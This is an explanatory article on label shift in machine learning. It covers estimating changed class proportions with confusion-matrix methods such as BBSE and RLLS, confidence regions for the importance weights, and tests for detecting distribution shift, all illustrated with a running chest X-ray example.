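# Label shift: estimating changed class proportions and adapting classifiers when the assumptions hold only in part

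## Shifts between training and deployment, and why some assumption is needed

Label shift occurs when the proportion of each class differs between the training data and the deployment data, but the members of each class look the same in both. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a medical example. In August a clinic trains a classifier to recognise pneumonia from the previous year's chest X-rays, of which 0.1% came from patients with the disease. For several months the classifier flags about 0.1% of new patients, but in January it flags 5%. The classifier is the same, so the incoming X-rays must have changed. The clinic wants to know whether the classifier is still accurate and what the real rate of pneumonia now is. Lipton and colleagues suspect the rate is above 5%, because a model trained when the disease was rare tends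 to decide against pneumonia in doubtful cases.

The clinic has labels for the old X-rays but not for the new ones. Researchers call the population that the labelled training data came from the source, and the population that the classifier is used on the target. Unsupervised domain adaptation is the task of adapting a classifier with labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Much of the work on the label shift version comes from Carnegie Mellon University, where Zachary Lipton, Saurabh Garg, Sivaraman Balakrishnan and their colleagues have studied how to estimate the new class proportions and what happens when the label shift assumption holds only in part.

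Safety researchers have taken an interest in distribution shift because a system that worked in testing can fail after its surroundings change. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) survey the connections between the two fields and treat label shift as one of three main kinds of distribution shift, alongside biased selection of training inputs and spurious correlation. They connect a loosened form of label shift to fairness. If a classifier flags the same share of diseased patients in every environment, and likewise for healthy patients, it satisfies a fairness criterion called equalised odds when each environment is treated as a group. They also connect the arrival of a class absent from training to the problem of getting a system to signal uncertainty. These links are between definitions, and they don't cover every safety problem. The survey places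 inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system pursues the objective its designers trained it on, under spurious correlation and not under label shift.

### Two ways for a population to change

Write x for an input such as an X-ray and y for its class, with p for probabilities in the source and q for probabilities in the target. The class proportions, or label marginal, are p(y). The class-conditional features p(x|y) describe what inputs look like within one class, for example what the X-rays of pneumonia patients look like. The probability of each class given an input is p(y|x), and this is the quantity a classifier tries to estimate. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

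p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x)

Each factorisation corresponds to a simple kind of change, in which the first factor changes and the second stays the same. Under label shift the target is q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y). Under covariate shift it is q(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x), so the distribution of inputs changes but the label probabilities for any given input do not.

Lipton and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose only feature is whether the patient coughs. Suppose that 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, fewer than one in a hundred coughing patients has it. If pneumonia rises to 5% and the rate of coughing within each group stays the same, about 30% of coughing patients have it. A clinic that assumed covariate shift would keep using the earlier probability of under 1% and badly underestimate the risk for coughing patients.

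The two assumptions are also incompatible in most cases of interest. If both held, the ratio q(x, y)/p(x, y) would equal both q(y)/p(y) and q(x)/p(x). At any input that could belong to either of two classes, q(y)/p(y) would then have to be the same for both. Since proportions sum to 1, that common value must be 1, which means nothing has shifted. The only exception is classes that never overlap, where the input alone determines the class.

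### Causes and effects

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) offers a way to choose between the two. It treats the distribution of an effect given its cause as a mechanism and assumes that this mechanism carries no information about how often each cause occurs, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. This independence usually fails in the direction from effect to cause, because the distribution of causes given an effect depends on both the mechanism and the frequency of the causes.

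When x causes y, p(y|x) is the mechanism, and covariate shift is the natural assumption. Their example is predicting how cells splice genetic sequences. Genomes differ between species, but the splicing machinery may be stable enough for a rule learned on one species to work on another. When y causes x, the classifier predicts a cause from its effect, which they call anticausal prediction, and label shift is the natural assumption. For example, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image, and how often people write sevens does not affect what a seven looks like. Lipton and colleagues also treat diagnosis as anticausal, since diseases cause symptoms. In *Causality for Machine Learning*, Schölkopf (2019) recalls finding that machine-learning classifiers more often seemed to be anticausal.

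Label shift can also hold by design. In a case-control study, researchers recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease, and the resulting classifier is then used in a population where most people are healthy. Because the researchers selected people only by class, the assumption is about as well justified as it can be. But if a clinic replaces its X-ray machine after the classifier is trained, pneumonia patients no longer produce the same images, so label shift is false even though the disease still causes the symptoms.

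The causal argument is only a guide. Schölkopf and colleagues prove no theorems in the 2012 paper, and they assume that no hidden third factor influences both cause and effect. Lipton and colleagues concede that with such a factor neither label shift nor covariate shift holds, though label shift may still be a fair approximation. Age could be such a factor, since older patients are more likely to catch pneumonia and their chests look different whether or not they have it. The label in the pneumonia example also records whether a physician diagnosed the disease, and if the physician diagnosed it from the X-ray, part of the causation runs from x to y. Assuming covariate shift instead doesn't avoid these problems, since, as *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) points out, that assumption is also untestable and involves causal assumptions of its own.

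### Two worlds with the same data

Even a large amount of unlabelled target data cannot make the assumption unnecessary, as a small example shows. Suppose X-rays come in three kinds, clear, hazy and dense, and half of the source patients are diseased. The classifier flags hazy and dense X-rays, so it flags 80% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones. After deployment the clinic sees 760 clear, 88 hazy and 152 dense X-rays per thousand. The table gives two populations that fit these counts, with diseased patients before the slash and healthy patients after it.

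| X-ray | Source, labelled | Target, unlabelled | Target if label shift holds | Target if covariate shift holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100 / 450 | 760 | 40 / 720 | 138 / 622 |
| Hazy | 60 / 40 | 88 | 24 / 64 | 53 / 35 |
| Dense | 340 / 10 | 152 | 136 / 16 | 148 / 4 |
| All | 500 / 500 | 1,000 | 200 / 800 | 339 / 661 |

In the first world, 20% of patients are diseased and most hazy X-rays belong to healthy people, so the most accurate classifier no longer flags them. This change raises accuracy from 88% to 92%. In the second world, about 34% are diseased and most hazy X-rays still mean disease, so the same change lowers accuracy from about 82% to about 80%. The clinic's data are identical in both worlds. More unlabelled X-rays would give more precise estimates of the proportions behind the counts of 760, 88 and 152, but would not show which world the clinic is in. The counts are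 equally compatible with a third world, in which a harmless new condition makes healthy lungs look dense.

Assuming covariate shift does not guarantee that a classifier can be adapted to the target. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) considers a learner that receives a finite labelled sample from the source and a finite unlabelled sample from the target. It proves that for any such learner and any sample sizes, there is a labelling consistent with covariate shift on which, with probability at least one half, the learner does no better than random guessing. For example, suppose the source inputs lie at the odd multiples of a tiny step along a line, all with label 0, and the target inputs lie at the even multiples. The two sets of inputs have nearly equal weight on any stretch of the line. The target labels could be all 0 or all 1. Both choices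 satisfy covariate shift because they agree with the source labels at every source point, and the learner receives the same data either way. Whatever classifier it returns, its errors under the two choices add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more.

A companion theorem replaces the similarity of the inputs with a different extra condition, that a single classifier from a known, simple family does well on both source and target. Covariate shift plus this condition is also not enough. An earlier result shows that the two extra conditions together are enough, even without covariate shift. But it is hard to check that such a classifier exists without target labels.

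The odd and even points never coincide, so the source does not cover the target, but Ben-David and colleagues note that the phenomenon remains even if the source gives every missing point a minute probability. With unlimited data, such a source would reveal p(y|x) everywhere, and assuming covariate shift would be enough. Real samples are finite, however, and a clinic never sees the same X-ray twice. In a follow-up, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012), Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions the total amount of data required grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, though unlabelled target data provably help in some settings.

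Such data can do harm as well. The 2010 paper contains two tasks with the same labelled source data and the same unlabelled target inputs. A common recipe gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target. In the first task this takes the error from 1 to 0, and in the second from 0 to 1. (The second task violates covariate shift, but the learner has no means of noticing.)

Label shift is a tractable assumption because it leaves little unknown. It holds the distribution of features within each class fixed, so a target with k classes differs from the source in only k − 1 numbers, whereas covariate shift leaves open the label of every kind of input that the source sample missed. Every target class must still occur in the source, which rules out classes that first appear after deployment. The classes must also look different enough for their proportions to be identifiable, meaning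 that no two sets of proportions produce the same mixture of inputs. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Winston and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that guarantees on the target are impossible without assumptions, but well-chosen assumptions can make them possible.

### Correcting a classifier when the new proportions are known

Suppose that label shift holds and that someone tells the clinic the new disease rate. Bayes' rule then does the rest, with no retraining. In the source, p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x)/p(y), and in the target q(x|y) = q(y|x) q(x)/q(y). Label shift makes the two left-hand sides equal. Setting the right-hand sides equal and solving for q(y|x) gives

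q(y|x) = [p(x)/q(x)] · [q(y)/p(y)] · p(y|x)

The first factor is the same for every class, so nobody has to estimate it; it follows from the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. The second is the importance weight w(y), the target proportion of a class divided by its source proportion. The recipe is to multiply each predicted probability by its class's weight and rescale:

q(y|x) = w(y) p(y|x) / Σ w(y′) p(y′|x), where the sum runs over all classes y′

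In the example, the classes are split 50/50 between disease and health in the source and 20/80 in the target, so the weights are 0.4 for disease and 1.6 for health. A patient with a hazy X-ray has a predicted disease probability of 0.60. Applying the weights gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for disease and 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 for health, and dividing 0.24 by their sum, 0.88, gives a corrected probability of about 0.27. This matches the table, where 24 of the 88 patients with hazy X-rays have the disease. The correction divides every patient's odds of disease by four, so the original predicted probability has to exceed 0.80 for disease to become the more likely diagnosis.

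The formula was already well known when Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), tried it on a small neural network. They trained the network on artificial data with two equally common classes and tested it at other proportions, averaging over ten runs. With the first class at 10% of the test cases, the network classified 90.1% correctly without correction and 94.0% after correction with the true proportions. At 20%, the figures were 90.3% and 92.2%. At 50%, where there is nothing to correct, both were 87.0%. These are modest gains on an easy problem, but the correction requires only one multiplication per class. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the two-class case as a theorem and stressed that it concerns true probabilities, not how a classifier estimates them or how good those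 estimates are.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a classifier is calibrated, 60% of the source patients with a score of 0.60 have the disease. If only half of them do, the correct target probability is 0.20, not the formula's 0.27. Many classifiers are miscalibrated. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent within each class, usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers* (2001), found that sorting the scores into bins improved them significantly. Even a classifier that is calibrated on the source loses its calibration under label shift, so a score of 0.60 that was right for hazy X-rays in the source is far too high in the target.

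All this requires the new disease rate, which the clinic does not know in January. Counting flags gives the wrong rate, since in the example the classifier flags 45% of patients in the source, where half are diseased, and 24% in the target, where the true rate is 20%. Averaging the uncorrected probabilities over the target patients gives about 34%, which is even further off. But the clinic can use labelled source data to build a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true class receives each predicted class. Here the classifier flags 80% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones. Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), the method of Lipton and colleagues, uses this table to recover the 20% disease rate from the 24% flag rate.

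## Estimating class proportions from a classifier's confusion matrix

BBSE assumes that label shift holds, that every class in the target also occurs in the source, and that the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, invertibility only means that the classifier flags diseased and healthy patients at different rates. The clinic can check this on labelled source data before it deploys the classifier. The other two assumptions concern the target, where the clinic has no labels.

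### From flag rates to class proportions

Write ŷ for the class that the classifier predicts. The classifier is a fixed function of the X-ray, so a patient's true class can affect the prediction only through the X-ray. Under label shift it therefore flags the same share of pneumonia patients in the source and the target, and likewise for healthy patients. In symbols, q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y). Summing over the true classes gives

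q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y) = Σ p(ŷ, y) w(y), where both sums run over all classes y

The second step replaces p(ŷ|y) with p(ŷ, y)/p(y) and uses the definition of the importance weight, w(y) = q(y)/p(y). Lipton and colleagues write the result as a matrix equation, μ = Cw. The vector μ contains the share of target cases that the classifier assigns to each class. C is the joint confusion matrix, whose entries are shares of the whole source population, one for each combination of predicted and true class. If C is invertible, then

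w = C⁻¹μ

and multiplying each weight by the source proportion of its class gives the target proportions. In practice the clinic estimates C from labelled source patients that it kept out of training, and μ by running the classifier on unlabelled target patients. As both samples grow, the estimates converge to the true values.

In the example, half the source patients are diseased and the classifier flags 80% of them, so 40% of all source patients are diseased and flagged and 10% are diseased and missed. Among healthy patients the corresponding shares are 5% and 45%. The classifier flags 24% of target patients, which gives two equations:

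0.40 w(disease) + 0.05 w(healthy) = 0.24

0.10 w(disease) + 0.45 w(healthy) = 0.76

The solution is w = (0.4, 1.6), so the target disease rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. With two classes, a shortcut is the Rogan–Gladen formula from epidemiology. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the overall flag rate, then divides by the difference in flag rates between people with and without the disease: (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20.

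The derivation doesn't require the classifier to be accurate, unbiased or calibrated. Suppose a much worse classifier flags 60% of diseased patients and 40% of healthy ones. In the target it flags 44% of patients, more than twice the true disease rate, but (0.44 − 0.40)/(0.60 − 0.40) is again 0.20. Even a classifier with its two labels swapped would work. The method also works with predicted probabilities in place of yes-or-no flags. The uncorrected probabilities averaged about 0.34 over the target patients. In the source, they average about 0.77 for diseased patients and 0.23 for healthy ones, and (0.34 − 0.23)/(0.77 − 0.23) is also about 0.20.

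The derivation uses label shift only to conclude that predictions within each class keep the same distribution. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (2023) points out that this is a weaker assumption than label shift. If the clinic's new X-ray machine changes the images but not the flag rate in either group, the estimate is still correct.

Lipton and colleagues also suggest a partial check on label shift. The clinic reweights its source X-rays with the estimated weights and compares them with the target X-rays. A mismatch larger than sampling error is evidence against label shift, but a match does not establish it. For example, applying weights of 0.4 and 1.6 to the source patients in the earlier table gives exactly 760 clear, 88 hazy and 152 dense X-rays per thousand, the same counts as in the world where covariate shift was true and 34% of patients were diseased.

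The estimator is much older than the name BBSE. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that Buck and Gart had used it in epidemiology in 1966 to compare a screening test with a reference test, and that Saerens and colleagues (2002) and Forman (2008) had returned to it. They claim that the error guarantees and the application to inputs with very many dimensions, such as images, are new. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) calls BBSE a simple "rebranding" of adjusted counting. Adjusted counting is the method's name in quantification, a separate field that studies how to estimate class proportions and that had little contact with the label shift literature.

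### How large the error can be

With finite samples both C and μ contain errors, and solving the equations can magnify them. Lipton and colleagues bound the squared error of the estimated weights ŵ:

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

Here n is the number of held-out labelled source examples, m is the number of unlabelled target examples, k is the number of classes, c is a constant and σ is the smallest singular value of C. Two sets of weights a distance d apart produce prediction rates at least σd apart, so when σ is small, quite different weights can produce nearly the same rates. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − 3kn⁻¹⁰ − 2km⁻¹⁰ if n > 80 log(n)/σ².

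The two terms in the bracket shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n and 1/m, so adding unlabelled X-rays cannot make up for a badly estimated confusion matrix. The classifier's quality affects the bound only through σ, which is about 0.35 for the classifier in the example, 0.10 for the 60/40 classifier, and 0.50 for a perfect one. Replacing the example's classifier with the 60/40 one makes the bound about twelve times larger and raises the minimum number of labelled patients from about 5,800 to over 90,000. These minimums reflect the theorem's caution more than what a clinic needs. A direct calculation is less pessimistic: if the clinic knows the confusion matrix exactly and runs the classifier on 1,000 target patients, the standard error of the estimated disease rate is about 2 percentage points with the example's classifier and about 8 with the 60/40 one.

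The size of w matters because it multiplies the errors in the confusion matrix. In the example, ‖w‖² is 2.72, compared with 2 when there is no shift. But if pneumonia rises from 0.1% of patients to 5%, its weight is 50 and ‖w‖² is about 2,500. A class that is rare in the source also keeps σ small, since σ for a perfect classifier equals the proportion of the rarest class. The clinic then has to correct for a large change using error rates measured on very few patients with pneumonia. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend equal class sizes for anyone who can choose which cases to label and doesn't know what shift to expect.

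If the classifier cannot tell two classes apart at all, σ is zero and the method fails. For example, if it flags 45% of both diseased and healthy patients, it will flag 45% of target patients whatever the disease rate is, so every rate fits the data equally well. With more than two classes, some proportions may still be recoverable. A classifier that confuses viral with bacterial pneumonia, but separates both from healthy lungs, can still be used to estimate the combined pneumonia rate.

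Lipton and colleagues offer three remedies for a matrix that has no inverse. One is to merge the confused classes and estimate their total. Another is to use predicted probabilities, which helps when a class is so rare that the classifier never predicts it. The confusion matrix then has a row of zeros, but the classifier may still give the rare class a higher probability when it is present, which is enough to make the matrix of average probabilities invertible. They also mention the pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest of the many solutions. It always produces an answer, but it does not recover the missing information. Since σ depends only on labelled source data, they suggest choosing the candidate classifier with the largest σ.

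### Retraining with the estimated weights

The clinic could use the estimated weights in the previous section's Bayes correction, but that correction needs calibrated probabilities. Lipton and colleagues instead train a new classifier, multiplying the loss on each source example (the penalty for a wrong prediction) by the weight of its class. In the clinic example, the loss is multiplied by 0.4 for diseased patients and by 1.6 for healthy patients. Under label shift, the weighted average loss over the source equals the ordinary average loss over the target, so a classifier with a low weighted loss on the source should also do well on the target.

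Their procedure splits the labelled data in half, trains a classifier on one half and measures its confusion matrix on the other. If σ falls below a chosen threshold, it sets all the weights to 1 and so makes no correction. Otherwise it solves for the weights and retrains. A clinic that already has a classifier can skip the split and use all its labelled data for the confusion matrix. Measuring the matrix on the training data would also save data, but would introduce a bias that Lipton and colleagues could not quantify.

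The equations can also produce impossible answers. If the disease nearly disappears and the classifier happens to flag only 8% of a target sample, the estimated disease rate is (0.08 − 0.10)/0.70, or about −3%, and the weight is negative. With a negative weight, retraining could lower the loss without limit by misclassifying diseased patients. The procedure therefore replaces negative weights with zero, so diseased patients no longer influence the retraining. Retraining can also make a classifier worse when nothing has shifted, because the estimated weights are never exactly 1. Where shifts are occasional, Lipton and colleagues propose correcting only after a statistical test on the classifier's predictions detects one.

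Later work cast doubt on whether the retraining step has much effect in large neural networks. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights between 256:1 and 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks called dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data this effect had disappeared for most ratios. With a majority vote over nine runs for each weighting, networks with different class weights agreed on the label of a test image 82% of the time, compared with 78% for networks with the same class weights but different random starting points.

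This is probably because weights determine which errors matter most, and a network that can fit every training example has no errors to trade off. For linear models on separable classes, earlier theory had shown that training converges to a boundary that depends only on where the examples lie. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) then analysed how weights change the speed of convergence in such models. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network parameters, restored some of the effect, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. They also repeated the label shift correction on ten classes of images, and its benefit appeared early in training and then faded. None of this affects the estimate of the class proportions, so a clinic with a large network can trust the 20% estimate even if retraining changes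 little.

### The first experiments

Lipton and colleagues tested the method in 2018 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They created the shifts artificially by resampling. In a tweak-one shift, one class receives a chosen proportion and the other nine share the rest equally. In a Dirichlet shift, they draw all ten proportions at random, with a parameter α that produces more uneven proportions the smaller it is. (They also removed part of one class from the training data, to test the detection of shifts.)

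Lipton and colleagues compared BBSE on MNIST with kernel mean matching, then the leading alternative. Kernel mean matching looks for class weights that make the source inputs resemble the target inputs across a large set of features, whereas BBSE matches only the classifier's predictions. Kernel mean matching inverts a matrix with one row and one column for every example, so its computing time grows with the cube of the number of examples. They could run it on at most about 8,000 examples, and they repeated those experiments 5 times, compared with 20 for BBSE. At the dataset sizes where both methods ran, the error of kernel mean matching fell more slowly than BBSE's as the amount of data increased. BBSE did worse than the baseline on extremely small datasets because it uses half its labelled data to estimate the confusion matrix.

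Kernel mean matching was infeasible on CIFAR-10, so they compared the retrained classifier only with an uncorrected one. They varied the tweaked class from 0% to 100% of the data and α from 1,000 down to 0.001, and reported that correction improved accuracy. They trained the network for only 10 passes through the data, and Byrd and Lipton later found that weights still matter at that early stage. Resampling guarantees that label shift holds, so these experiments show how well the method works with limited data but not how often its main assumption is true.

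### Regularised estimation

BBSE's weak point is that it inverts the confusion matrix. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) notes that inversion can amplify slight errors in the matrix, and a small sample can make those errors larger. Suppose the classifier flags 60% of diseased patients and 40% of healthy ones, but in an unlucky sample the clinic measures these rates as 52% and 48%. With 44% of the target flagged, the estimated disease rate is (0.44 − 0.48)/(0.52 − 0.48), or −100%.

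Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, proposed a more stable estimator, RLLS. They work with the amount of shift, θ = w − 1, which is zero when nothing has changed. Let b be the change in the classifier's prediction rates between source and target. In the example b is (−0.21, 0.21), because the share of flagged patients falls from 45% to 24%. RLLS chooses the θ that minimises

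‖Cθ − b‖ + Δ‖θ‖

where the clinic plugs in its estimates of C and b. The first part measures how badly a proposed shift fits the observed change in predictions. The second part is a penalty on large shifts, and Δ reflects how uncertain the confusion matrix is. If the matrix is nearly singular, a huge θ might fit slightly better than a small one, but the penalty rules it out. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues penalise the length of θ and not its square, because squaring would pull large genuine shifts too far towards zero.

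The second step decides how much of the estimate to use. The final weights are 1 + λθ, with λ between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). In the example θ is (−0.6, 0.6), so λ = 0.5 gives weights of 0.7 and 1.3 and treats the disease rate as 35%, halfway between the source's 50% and the true 20%. That sounds like a strange thing to want, but the bound on the retrained classifier's error explains it. Apart from a term for ordinary learning error, the bound is

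(1 − λ)‖θ‖ + λε

where ε bounds the error in estimating θ. Ignoring a shift costs as much as the shift is large, and correcting for it costs as much as the estimate is bad. This leads to a simple rule, which is to correct fully once the target sample is large enough for ε to fall below the largest shift that the clinic expects, and otherwise not at all. With 1,000 labelled patients and an expected shift as large as the example's, the rule requires about 14 target patients for the example's classifier and about 300 for the 60/40 one. The rule leaves out logarithmic factors, so these figures are only rough.

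The bound on ε resembles the one for BBSE, but it needs no minimum sample size, and its term for the target sample grows with the number of classes only through σ. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues believed they had given the first bound on the error of a retrained classifier under label shift without target labels. They also extended it to cases where the label shift assumption fails slightly. The bound then grows by 2(1 + λ)d, where d measures the average relative difference between the class-conditional features of source and target. This increase is 2d with no correction (λ = 0) and 4d with full correction (λ = 1).

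RLLS beat BBSE in every setting, by varying amounts, in experiments on the same two image collections with similar artificial shifts. With large target samples and large shifts, it reduced the error in the weights by about a factor of ten. One experiment used 1,000 source digits and made five of the ten classes rare. The uncorrected classifier was best with a handful of target examples, a partial correction was best with between 10 and 500, and the full correction was best with more than 1,000. When the initial classifier was poor, full correction needed more target examples to be worthwhile, as the theory predicts.

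The theoretical penalty was too strong in practice, and 0.01 times its size worked better, so Azizzadenesheli and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune. They also warn that the uncorrected classifier sometimes beat both methods and that real data usually violate the label shift assumption, so the practical benefit remains uncertain. RLLS has nonetheless become a common choice. *RLSbench* (2023), a benchmark of adaptation methods, uses it as the default estimator of target proportions. The main alternative to confusion-matrix methods is the likelihood estimator, which uses the predicted probabilities more fully but depends on their calibration.

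### Confidence regions from constraints

RLLS stabilises the estimate but still returns a single set of weights, and the error bounds contain unknown constants, so a clinic cannot use them to calculate a margin of error. Bayesian versions of BBSE, such as *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025), continue to appear. In *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (September 2026), Li, Han and Ma instead construct a region that contains the true weights with a chosen probability at any sample size, provided that label shift holds.

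A 2023 method by Si and colleagues starts with a confidence interval for every entry of the confusion matrix and every target prediction rate, then carries these intervals through the usual steps for solving linear equations. The resulting intervals for the weights are valid but too wide, because one step may use the upper end of an input interval while another uses the lower end of the same interval, and no single matrix has both values. In a two-class example by Li and colleagues, this method gives a lower limit of 0.111 for one of the weights, but the lowest value that any permitted matrix can produce is 0.118.

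Li and colleagues keep every set of non-negative weights that satisfies two conditions for each predicted class, rather than solving the equations. With the upper ends of the matrix intervals, the weights must produce at least the lowest plausible prediction rate. With the lower ends, they must produce at most the highest plausible rate. Li and colleagues prove that this region contains exactly the weights that some permitted matrix and some permitted prediction rates would yield, so no smaller region is correct given the same intervals. Because the conditions are linear, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the smallest and largest value of each weight. The resulting ranges are never wider than those of the older method.

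How much this helps depends on the number of classes. In the running example, with 1,000 labelled source patients, 1,000 target patients and 95% confidence, approximate intervals put the disease weight between about 0.17 and 0.65, and so the disease rate between 8% and 33%. The older method gives practically the same range for the weight, 0.16 to 0.65. With 200 or more classes, however, Li and colleagues found in simulations that the older intervals were typically almost 2,000 times longer. Requiring a guarantee at any sample size widens the 8% to 33% range, because the method must allow for errors in all six intervals at once and ignores the fact that the entries of the matrix sum to 1. Using that fact would shrink the region but remove the simple shape that makes it easy to compute.

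The main use that Li and colleagues have in mind is conformal prediction, in which a classifier outputs a set of possible labels that should contain the true one in, say, 90% of cases. Under label shift the size of the set depends on the importance weights. In tests on news articles and images, sets based on the single BBSE estimate fell short of 90% under extreme shifts. Sets that allowed for every weight in the new region stayed above 90% and were not much larger than sets based on the true weights. (For speed, Li and colleagues checked only 1,000 random points in the region, so the formal guarantee does not cover these results.)

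They also tested a naturally occurring shift by training classifiers on objects in street scenes from Singapore and applying them to scenes from Boston, where trailers are about 26 times as common. Even the true weights gave less than 90% coverage, which suggests that the objects look different in the two cities. The sets based on confidence regions still reached 90%. To find out why, Li and colleagues ran a simulation with five classes in which they could violate label shift by increasing every class's variance by 20% in the target. The table shows how often sets with nominal 90% coverage contained the true label.

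| Samples | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift holds, new region | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% | 90.7% | 90.5% |
| Violated, true weights | 87.2% | 87.3% | 87.2% | 87.3% | 87.2% |
| Violated, BBSE estimate | 86.6% | 87.1% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Violated, new region | 91.3% | 91.1% | 89.1% | 87.8% | 87.5% |

With few samples, the region is wide enough that it happens to cover the error from the violation as well as the sampling error. More data narrows the region but does not remove the error from the violation, so coverage falls towards that of the single estimate. A clinic that saw good coverage in a small pilot could therefore lose it as it collects more records, even if its patients change no further.

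## Detecting a shift and predicting accuracy without labels

Correcting a classifier when the class proportions haven't changed can make it worse, so the clinic first needs to know whether they have. Lipton and colleagues derive a test for this from the same equations as BBSE. The clinic may also want to know whether the classifier still works, which is a separate and harder question.

### Testing the predictions

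The test compares the classifier's predictions on held-out source patients and on target patients. Under the three assumptions of BBSE, the class proportions are the same in source and target exactly when the proportions of the predictions are the same. If the class proportions are the same, the prediction proportions must be too, because the flag rate within each group is fixed under label shift. The converse follows from μ = Cw. The source prediction rates equal C times a vector of ones. If the target rates are the same, then Cw equals that product too, and because C has an inverse, every weight must be 1. In the running example, the flag rate is 10% plus 0.7 times the disease rate, so it can equal the source's 45% only if half the patients are diseased.

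The clinic therefore needs only a two-sample test, a standard way to judge whether two samples could come from the same distribution. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed. If the clinic raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05, it will get an alarm in about 5% of tests when nothing has changed. It could also run such a test on the X-rays themselves, but each has many thousands of pixels, and detecting the same change in that many dimensions takes far more data.

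The smallest shift the clinic can detect depends on the classifier. Suppose the disease rate falls from 50% to 45%. The flag rate falls by 3.5 percentage points with the example's classifier and by 1 point with the 60/40 classifier. To detect the fall four times out of five, the clinic would need about 3,100 source patients and 3,100 target patients with the first classifier, and about 39,000 of each with the second.

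Lipton and colleagues tried the test in 2018 on the MNIST digits. They split the images into training, validation and test sets of 20,000 each and removed a fraction of the fives from the first two, so that fives were more common in the test set. They trained a small network for five passes through the data and compared its predictions on the validation and test sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. When they removed no fives, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the false alarm rate was correct. When they removed half of the fives, the test detected the shift more often than the kernel B-test, then a leading method for comparing images directly, and nearly as often as an ideal test with access to the true labels. A network trained for only one pass gave a much weaker test, and the smallest singular value of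 its confusion matrix was lower.

### What an alarm means

The test also reacts to other kinds of shift. If the inputs have the same distribution in source and target, so do the predictions of any fixed classifier. A change in the distribution of the predictions therefore means that the distribution of the inputs has changed, whether or not label shift holds, but it does not identify the kind of shift. In the earlier table of clear, hazy and dense X-rays, the flag rate falls from 45% to 24% under both label shift and covariate shift.

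Without label shift, the inputs can change while the distribution of predictions stays the same, so unchanged predictions do not rule out a shift. Suppose half the patients still have the disease, but a new X-ray machine leads the classifier to flag 60% of diseased patients and 30% of healthy ones. The flag rate is still 45%, so the test detects no change, while accuracy falls from 85% to 65%. Comparing predicted probabilities instead of flags might reveal this particular change. But if the distribution of X-rays stays the same and only their relationship to the disease changes, because a new condition produces images that used to indicate pneumonia, no test on unlabelled data can detect the change.

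Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested how well shift detection works when the label shift assumption may not hold. Their methods reduce each image to a few numbers and run a two-sample test on those. Some reductions ignore the classifier. Principal components analysis keeps the directions in which the images vary most, random projections keep randomly chosen directions, and an autoencoder learns to compress images so that they can be reconstructed. Other reductions use the classifier's predicted probabilities or only its predicted class. They also trained domain classifiers, which try to tell source images from target images. If a domain classifier beats chance on images it has not seen, the two distributions differ.

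When a reduction left several numbers per image, they compared a joint kernel test on all the numbers with a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each. Running many tests produces more false alarms, so they divided the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The separate tests performed about as well as the joint one despite this severe correction, which surprised them.

They simulated shifts on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by removing some or all of a class, adding noise, rotating and zooming images, or altering images to fool a classifier. Each change affected 10%, 50% or all of the images, or of the class concerned. The table shows the average share of these shifts that some of the methods detected, by number of target images.

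| Method | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probabilities, separate tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted class only | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels, separate tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder, joint test | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

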